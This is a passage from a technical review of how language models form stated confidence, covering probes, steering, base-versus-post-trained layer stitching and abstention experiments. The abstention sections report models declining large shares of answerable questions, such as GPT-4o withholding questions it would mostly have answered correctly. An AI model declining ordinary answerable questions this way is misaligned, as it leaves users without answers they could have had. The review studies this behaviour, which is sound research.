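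This looks like a nearly complete repair, but the Brier score shows otherwise. Llama's average stated confidence was 77% and its ECE was 0.57, so it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. Stating 20% every time would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After mean ablation, Llama's Brier score was 0.161. Its stated confidence was thus no more useful than a constant. The same comparison is possible for Qwen, using the steering strength that gave the best Brier score:

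| Model and questions | Accuracy | Brier, unaltered | Brier, mean ablation | Brier, best steering | Brier, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 20% | 0.495 | 0.161 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 17% | 0.430 | 0.244 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 21% | 0.485 | 0.304 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 62% | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Moderate steering preserved some information. With α at 0.5, Llama's ECE on PopQA was 0.063, so its reliability term was at least 0.063² = 0.004. Its resolution was therefore at least 0.004 + 0.160 − 0.146 = 0.018, about a tenth of the uncertainty term. Raising α to 0.6 cut the ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the best ECE came at a strength that had removed nearly all the useful variation. With α at 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170, the same scores a model with 17% accuracy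 would get by stating 0% every time.

Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, but they do compare their interventions with Platt scaling fitted on half of the answers. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than both mean ablation and the best steering in all four tests, including Llama on PopQA (0.008 against 0.018). It does this without changing the order of the stated scores, as long as its fitted slope is positive. The interventions are therefore good evidence that a few mid-to-late components control the level of stated confidence, but not that altering them makes stated confidence reflect the model's internal information about whether its answer is correct.

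Training can also change this late stage. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence, and the share of errors with confidence above 50% fell by more than a factor of ten. The hidden states at the confidence token formed a smoother progression from low to high confidence. The paper concludes that the signal already existed in the pretrained model and that training made the model better at translating it into a number. But the last hidden state determines the number, so that state would become more orderly even if the important change had occurred much earlier in the network.

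### Joining base and post-trained layers

To find out where post-training makes a difference, researchers need to compare a model's base and post-trained versions. Laubrock did this for six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, but studied their judgements of authorship and truth, not their confidence. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper segment or textbook summary.

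Laubrock measured how well the model's log-odds for the two answers ranked the texts, using a quantity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Chance is 0, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative d′ means that the ranking is partly reversed.

Probes distinguished human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did equally well, so the cues were mostly ordinary features of style. The models made little use of these cues when answering, and their answers often ranked the texts worse than chance. A badly placed threshold, as in Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, can't explain a ranking below chance. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average, though the effect varied with the model and prompt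 wording.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, the decline on the summaries came with SFT. Laubrock stitched the base and SFT versions together, which works without further training because both descend from the same weights. Each model has 32 layers:

| Version | Apertus 1.5 8B, d′ | OLMo 2 7B, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 (8 lower layers) | −0.01 (16 lower layers) |
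| Lower layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 (8 lower layers) | −0.48 (6 lower layers) |

The early layers determined the result, whereas the upper layers would have done so if SFT had changed only the final step from representation to answer. But some stitched models did better or worse than both of the models they were built from, so stitching itself can affect the results. On the chats, the base model's early layers removed the effect of SFT, but the SFT model's early layers alone did not reproduce it.

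Laubrock then swapped hidden states between the two versions at selected tokens. At layer 16, swapping the states over the text changed nothing, while swapping those over the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. In the lower layers, the states over the text carried part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2. When a probe was trained on one version, base or final, and applied to the other, its d′ over the text fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Probes refit at this token also did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts, so some information had become harder to read there.

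One further test comes closer to confidence. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. For an ideal judge, this change should raise the log-odds of "AI" by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77.

Log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. Log-odds also varied much more from text to text after post-training, so part of this overreaction came from a general increase in their scale. Li and colleagues saw a similar increase when they trained language models by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

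### When post-training repairs an answer

Post-training harmed another judgement on average, but it improved the judgement of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," in models whose base versions did poorly on them. Although probes could read the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model, the Apertus base model ranked them backwards (d′ = −0.88). SFT raised its d′ to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. OLMo 2 improved from 0.80 to 3.36. OLMo 3's base model was already at the maximum, and post-training lowered its d′ to 3.80.

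Laubrock suggests that the direction depends on the training data. The SFT data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but a search found none to judge whether a text was by a person or an AI. To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 authorship judgements of news articles. These are the values of d′ for the answers:

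| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Adding correctly labeled news examples to the training made the model's answers about chats worse, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chats. After this training, the model's answers about individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted on the base model, compared with 0.04 when the labels were random. The model had learned from the added examples to use information it already represented, even where it was misleading.

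This is a warning to anyone training calibrated confidence on a narrow set of questions. However, the experiment does not explain the original decline. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it, perhaps because they were only 2% of the official SFT data.

### Why the early and late results are compatible

Zhao and colleagues point to middle and late layers, while Laubrock's stitching points to early and middle ones. The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues looked for the components that changed one model's confidence between two prompts, whereas Laubrock looked for the layers whose weights accounted for the difference between two versions of a model given the same prompt.

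Suppose an early layer writes 1 for a doubtful answer and 0 for a reliable one, and a late layer sets the confidence score to 5 minus three times that number. If post-training makes the early layer always write 0, the model becomes overconfident because every answer scores 5. Replacing the early layer with the base model's version fixes this, while altering the late layer also changes the stated confidence. The two results are compatible because the first experiment identifies the layer that post-training changed, and the second identifies a layer that affects the score.

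The result also depends on which tokens the experimenter intervenes on. In OLMo 2, Laubrock traced the repair of negated statements through the network. At layer 12, the states over the statement carried 82% of the repair. By layer 16, the states after the statement carried 97%, but the final token alone did not carry most of it until layer 20. Intervening only at the final token would have placed the repair much later than it began. Zhao and colleagues replaced components' outputs only at that token. Several of Llama's early networks ranked highly in their attribution but had no effect when replaced individually, though they may still contribute at earlier tokens.

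*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) directly compares six matched pairs of base and post-trained models. Zhou decoded every layer and used the KL divergence to measure how far each layer's distribution was from the model's final distribution. The instruction-tuned models stayed farther from their final predictions until later in the network. This gap remained (0.43 nats with the logit lens) when Zhou compared only tokens on which the two versions were equally confident at the end, so greater final confidence can't explain the delay.

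Zhou also exchanged blocks of the small neural networks between the base and tuned models. Putting the tuned model's late networks into the base model increased the late distance by 0.34 nats, and the reverse exchange reduced it by 0.51. Early exchanges had much smaller effects, and random changes of matching size had almost none. Replacing the late networks in the tuned Gemma 3 4B with those from the base model lowered MMLU accuracy only from 51.7% to 48.3%, but judges preferred the original tuned model's replies on 94.7% of ordinary assistant prompts. The late networks therefore appear to affect how the model replies more than what it knows.

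Zhou did not measure calibration and leaves it for later work. The most direct test would be to compute ECE and AUROC at every layer in matched base and post-trained models, then repeat the stitching with stated confidence as the output. No such study seems to have appeared. If the two models ranked answers equally well in their middle layers but only the base model corrected its confidence near the end, post-training would have distorted a late step. If the middle layers already differed in how well they ranked answers, the change would have begun earlier, and correcting the final layers could not fully undo it.

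## Interventions on how stated confidence is formed

To find out whether a model uses the information that probes detect, researchers change the hidden states during a run and check whether the stated confidence changes.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used several such interventions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to choose between two hypotheses. One is that a model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. The other is that it evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result in its hidden states and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

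Most of the experiments used the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". These models cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the instructions. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have begun evaluating the answer before it processed the instructions.

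### Changing the hidden state after the answer

To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 correct answers with the highest confidence ratings and subtracted the average for 25 correct answers with the lowest. Since all 50 answers were correct, the vector can't simply represent correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the model's confidence rating and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

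Activation patching gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which hid the answer from the model, and its confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. In a separate noising test, they kept the answer intact and replaced only the state at the line break with an average. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25.

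The state at the line break might contain the answer itself instead of an evaluation of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped states between questions. When they gave a question with a high confidence rating the line-break state from one with a low rating, its rating fell. The reverse swap raised the rating. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings. The state therefore carries some information about confidence that is not tied to a particular answer.

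Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how this information travels. They used both the full prompt and a shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Prompt | Blocked attention | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | From the final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
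| Short | From the final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| Short | From the line break to the answer | about 20% |
| Full | From all later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| Full | From all later tokens except the line break to the answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, attention from the line break to the answer mattered most around layers 22 to 28, and attention from the colon to the line break mattered most around layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with the model storing an evaluation at the line break and retrieving it later. Blocking direct attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

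The last row of the table complicates this account. When the line break was the only later token that could attend to the answer, 40% of the ratings changed. Many of the blocked tokens belong to the rating instructions, so part of the evaluation may happen when the model is asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant pathway in their experiments but not the only one.

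The results were broadly similar in Qwen2.5 7B, with confidence given as a percentage, and on other question sets. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping the internal state at the line break worked, but replacing it with an average had no effect. The reasoning text also contained information about confidence, so the model could probably get it from the text.

It is less certain that models evaluate every answer as they write it. The prompt began by introducing an answer the model had given earlier, which may itself encourage evaluation. The study also included no base models, so it does not show whether post-training created or changed this process.

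### More information, but not better discrimination

The stored evaluation seems to be more than a record of the answer's token probabilities, because those probabilities predict Gemma's ratings poorly. Kumaran and colleagues summarised them in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break raised this by 38 percentage points.

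That figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best, so some of this information may play no part in the rating. Probes could also read confidence at the token after the line break, where none of the interventions had much effect. Still, swapping and steering show that at least some of the information at the line break affects the rating, and token probabilities account for only a small part of the rating's variation.

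The additional information did not make the ratings better at separating right from wrong answers. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The ratings were reasonably calibrated for an assistant, with an ECE of 0.12.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that overconfidence arises because a model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence along separate directions. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state without solving the problem. Both probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

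In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one linear probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites this result as evidence of a "readout failure".

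A low cosine only weakly supports that conclusion because probes with very different weights can give similar scores, as Ying and colleagues' results showed. For example, if two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and one that reads only the second have perpendicular weights, but their scores also rise and fall together. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found in simulations that, with enough dimensions, concepts tend to get nearly perpendicular directions even when they depend on each other.

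Miao and Ungar checked for hidden overlap between accuracy and stated confidence by finding ten directions for each. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, which makes a large overlap unlikely. But if a model's stated confidence hardly follows its accuracy, we wouldn't expect probes for the two to share a direction. The separation may then only show that the model is miscalibrated, not why.

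The angle also depends on how researchers find the directions. When Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine between the two directions in the same base model reached +0.26. A difference between averages includes everything that tends to differ between the two groups, whereas regression gives less weight to whatever does not help its prediction.

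*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the directions for stated confidence and for the token probability of the chosen option in two instruct models. Their cosine was about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 31B. Token probability is not the same as accuracy, but in that study it separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. The directions for different confidence signals in assistants are therefore not always nearly perpendicular.

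### The reversal when a model rates and solves together

Miao and Ungar also prompted the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. The cosine between the two difference-of-averages directions then fell to −0.63 at one layer. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well.

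This explanation is doubtful because the researchers recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate its confidence. They had also instructed the model to give its rating before its solution. The reversal may instead come from the wording of the request, or from the model preparing to write a solution. Researchers could test whether reasoning is responsible by comparing the directions before and after the model solves the problem.

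### Steering stated confidence towards a probe's estimate

To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar turned the accuracy probe's output into a target for each question. They measured how much stated confidence changed at different steering strengths, then used this relationship to choose the strength that should produce the target. These are the ECEs on mathematics problems:

| Model | Stated confidence, no steering | Stated confidence, steered to target |
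|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These gains are large, but they come from the probe's estimate, which Miao and Ungar had fitted and recalibrated on questions with known accuracy. Steering only makes the model state that estimate. Any other method of setting the stated number to the estimate would produce the same gains, including displaying the probe's output directly. The result confirms that the probe is useful and that stated confidence can be adjusted, but it does not show that the model would have been calibrated if its own accuracy signal had reached the output.

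The way they built the steering vector supports this reading. They added notes to the prompt that pushed the model towards high or low confidence, such as a warning that it was probably wrong, then compared hidden states for the same question under different notes. Comparing within a question removes differences in difficulty, but it also removes whatever distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. The vector therefore mostly represents how confident the prompt made the model sound.

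Miao and Ungar applied vectors from base models to the corresponding instruct models, with these effects on average stated confidence in per cent:

| Instruct model | Strength −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

They take this as evidence that post-training preserved the confidence signal and that instruct models may be overconfident because they fail to read it out. But they transferred the vector for stated confidence, so the transfer's success shows only that a direction for sounding confident survived post-training, at least partly. To test whether the accuracy signal also survived, they would have to apply the base model's accuracy probe to the instruct model, or refit it there. The refit probes of Teplica and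 colleagues provide more relevant evidence.

The interventions were also very strong. A strength of 0.75 adds a vector three quarters as long as the average hidden state, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used vectors 6% and 15% as long in their main steering experiments. In Llama, a vector a quarter as long as the hidden state lowered confidence by only two points, but one half as long lowered it by almost 49. This abrupt change could partly reflect general disruption of the model, and Miao and Ungar report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

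*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of unused information in an instruct model. Qwen3-4B solved mathematics problems and then wrote "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. A probe at layer 18 estimated the probability that a "yes" accompanied a wrong answer. When that probability was at least 50%, the method rescaled the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers, using factors learned from graded answers.

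The intervention at the last token before the "yes" or "no" changed 82.2% of the unwarranted "yes" replies to "no", along with 10.8% of the warranted ones. The AUROC of the model's probability for "yes" rose from 0.665 to 0.903, and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. Since the probe read hidden states that the intervention had not changed, those states evidently contained information about the assistant's errors that its normal replies largely left out. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.817. As in Miao and Ungar's method, a probe trained on graded answers determined which replies to change, so the gain does not show that either model could have made these corrections by itself.

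### A direction for hedged wording

Most people see a model's uncertainty in its wording rather than in a percentage. Ji and colleagues looked for the hidden-state direction behind phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". They sampled several answers to each question and had Llama 3.1 70B score how hesitant each one sounded. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for the questions with the most hesitant answers and those with the least, measured at the last token of the question.

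Adding the resulting vector made three instruct models answer more hesitantly, and subtracting it made them answer more assertively. A vector from TriviaQA had the same effect on two other question sets. This is good evidence that one direction can control hedging, though other directions may affect it too.

The moderate correlation between hedging and semantic entropy varied widely with the model and the question set. These are the values before any intervention:

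| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The lowest values probably exaggerate the mismatch. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, its wording is very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is low because all the replies mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 42.8% of the questions in PopQA but only 5.4% of those in TriviaQA. Many of these refusals may have been appropriate even though they lowered the correlation.

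Ji and colleagues then steered hedging to match semantic entropy. When they detected a likely wrong answer, they added the hedging vector in proportion to the gap between the answer's semantic entropy and its expressed uncertainty. They also tried random vectors of the same strength. The table gives the percentage of questions to which Llama 3.1 8B gave a confident wrong answer:

| Question set | No steering | Random vector | Hedging vector |
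|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction, so most of the benefit there came from disturbing suspicious answers in any direction. The hedging vector had a clearer effect of its own on the other two datasets. Steering also lowered the share of correct answers from 48.5% to 46.4%, averaged over the three datasets. The information about which answers needed hedging again came from outside the normal run, here from sampling each question repeatedly.

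### How a real evaluation can be badly calibrated

Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show that a model's stated confidence can depend on an evaluation inside the model. That evaluation may still poorly predict whether the answer is right, because other things can affect it, such as how familiar the answer sounds.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and its evaluation registers only whether an answer sounds familiar. It states 95% for familiar answers and 75% for the rest:

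| Answer sounds | Right | Wrong | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 45 | 25 | 95% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar | 15 | 15 | 75% | 50% |

Swapping the stored evaluations of a familiar and an unfamiliar answer would change the stated confidence every time, so an experimenter would rightly conclude that the model uses its evaluation. But the ECE is 0.29 and the AUROC is only 0.56. Recalibrating the two confidence values to 64% and 50% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.56, because the evaluation lacks the information needed to better distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

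Results from instruct models suggest that something like this happens. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found raises confidence in the model's answer largely regardless of whether the answer is true. In Kumaran's tests of eight models, stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one hidden state in Gemma 3 27B accounted for nearly all the predictable variation in both stated confidence and token probability on multiple-choice questions. But a probe on that state separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

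Post-training could make stated confidence worse by changing how the model evaluates its answer, for example by making fluent answers seem more reliable, or by changing the rating it gives for the same evaluation. To tell which happened, researchers could swap the hidden states at the line break between the base and post-trained versions of a model on the same questions and answers, then compare the ratings.

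## Interventions on whether a model declines to answer

A model's uncertainty may affect whether it answers, even if its stated confidence does not reflect that uncertainty. Suppose an assistant states 95% confidence in nearly every answer but says "I don't know" mostly when it would have been wrong. Its stated confidence does little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but the information in its hidden states still affects whether they get an answer.

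*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

- In the first, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled with a temperature fitted on other questions, and asked for a stated confidence in a separate prompt.
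- In the second, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
- In the third, the researchers steered Gemma's hidden states while it made this choice.
- In the fourth, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold.

The first phase offered no way to abstain, so the confidence measured there cannot be a by-product of a decision to do so.

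In the second phase, the models declined between 27% (Gemma) and 82% (DeepSeek) of the questions, although every question had a correct option. They were only somewhat more accurate on the questions they answered. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. If its choices otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

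### The confidence at which a model abstains

The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = sigmoid(β_0 + β_C C + β_D D),

where C is the rescaled token probability from the first phase and D is how easy the question is, measured by the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. A model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, so the indifference point is

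C* = −(β_0 + β_D D) / β_C.

For Gemma, the fitted values were β_0 = 2.692, β_C = −5.575 and β_D = −0.837, and the average D was 0.66. This gives

C* = (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575 = 0.384.

On a question of average difficulty, Gemma was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38%. Its predicted abstention rate falls gradually around this point, from 61% at 30% confidence to 23% at 60% confidence. Qwen and DeepSeek were evenly split between abstaining and answering at much higher confidence levels, 67.5% and 74.2% respectively.

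In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large a standardised effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search found relevant text. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. For Gemma, confidence and difficulty together gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.084, on a scale where 0 means the predictors do not help and 1 means they predict every decision with certainty.

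### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped to predict abstention:

| Model | AUROC for correctness, token probability | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | Pseudo-R² for abstention, token probability | Pseudo-R² for abstention, stated confidence | Pseudo-R² for abstention, both |
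|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The last three columns also include the other predictors, which reached only 0.034 to 0.084 by themselves. In every model, each kind of confidence improved the prediction when added to the other.

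In a follow-up by Kumaran, models answered first and decided later whether to show the answer to a user. To isolate what stated confidence adds, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict linearly. In four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So some of what leads these models to withhold an answer has little to do with whether the answer is wrong. Still, four reasoning models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones on every question set, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

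A probe on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered in the first phase predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence. A correctness probe's score added nothing (0.51). The researchers conclude that Gemma does not use any privileged knowledge of correctness when it abstains. This conclusion depends on the correctness probe, which was weak and could have missed such knowledge.

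### How much depends on the prompt

The second-phase prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it is "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran left out a similar warning in the follow-up, GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72.2% to 34.6%. Stated confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness, so the warning did not create that pattern. But an indifference point is measured under one prompt and may be quite different in ordinary use.

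The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, despite the warning. That is reasonable, since so few abstentions are hard to model. But the finding that confidence guides abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain fairly often. It doesn't cover models that almost never abstain, whose uncertainty is the most likely to have no effect on whether they answer.

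The fourth phase varied the instructed threshold from 0 to 100%. If a model followed the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold. The fitted figure was 1.05 points for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.80 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemma. With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Even then, Gemma's decisions followed the threshold in the prompt far more closely than its own confidence. Adding confidence to a statistical model based on the threshold alone raised pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368, compared with 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o.

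### Steering Gemma's decision

Prediction alone cannot show that confidence causes abstention, so the researchers also intervened on Gemma's hidden states. They looked at questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase and computed a margin for each:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining.

They averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token for 25 questions with large margins and subtracted the same average for 25 questions with small margins. They added or subtracted the resulting vector on 500 other questions, at strengths of up to 6% of the hidden state's length.

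Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, so the additional answers were right about 51% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing.

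This is a large effect for such a small change to the hidden state, but it is hard to interpret because the margin used to build the vector includes the probability of abstaining. In the high-margin group, the average probability was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining, while in the low-margin group the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The abstain option therefore accounted for about 30% of the difference in margin between the groups. The vector may represent a preference for abstaining as well as confidence in the answer, so adding it could change that preference directly.

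### What the mediation analysis can show

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the steering effect passed through each of two intermediate quantities. One was a shift in confidence:

M = change in the best answer's probability − change in the probability of abstaining.

Steering shifted Gemma's confidence, and this shift accounted for 67% of the effect on abstention. Steering also changed the rule that links the best answer's probability to the chance of abstaining, which accounted for 26%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by changing Gemma's confidence.

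The analysis does not resolve the objection, because M is the change in the margin. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the margin was below zero, and anything that makes it abstain more must lower the margin.

Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, Gemma's averages without steering. A vector that only doubles the odds of abstaining raises the probability of abstaining to 0.40. The four answers then share 0.60 instead of 0.75, so the best one falls to 0.30. Gemma abstains, and M is −0.22. The mediation analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, even though the best answer still has 49% of the four answers' combined probability.

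Controlling for question difficulty gave a similar result (71%), but M still included the abstain option. A better test would measure how steering changes the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another. If low-confidence steering brought them closer together, it would have changed more than the model's tendency to abstain.

### A vector from before the model could abstain

Kumaran's follow-up avoids part of this problem. Kumaran built a vector in Gemma 4 31B from questions with high and low stated confidence, using hidden states recorded just after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues had found that changing the hidden state changes stated confidence. The prompt had not mentioned abstaining at that point, so the vector could not contain a preference for a particular abstain option. Kumaran also removed the vector's component along the token-probability direction.

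Adding this vector in the later prompt still shifted the decision. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention, and steering towards high confidence lowered it slightly, from a baseline of only about 15%. A vector for token probability, with the stated-confidence direction removed, also had an effect. This is better evidence than the original steering experiment that an evaluation of the answer can affect whether the model withholds it.

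The evaluation may still mostly reflect the model's tendency to keep its answer. A probe on the same hidden state predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68. Most of the signal therefore appeared after the model had processed the options and its answer, but before the prompt gave it the option to abstain. Gemma 4 clearly used internal information when it abstained, but this information was only moderately related to whether its answer was correct.

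### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

None of these experiments compared a model with its base version. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Do I Know This Entity?*, where they looked for features in base Gemma 2 models and tested them in the chat versions. They asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

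The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They kept the features that best separated known from unknown names across all four categories. One was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

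In the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so steering alone is weak evidence of what the model normally does, even with random features of the same strength as a comparison. A more convincing test altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

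The chat model therefore depends on a direction that existed before post-training. The base model could already distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and post-training apparently taught the chat model to use this information to decline when a name was unfamiliar. This fits the earlier finding of Shi, Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning can stop a model from admitting ignorance while probes still detect unanswerable questions.

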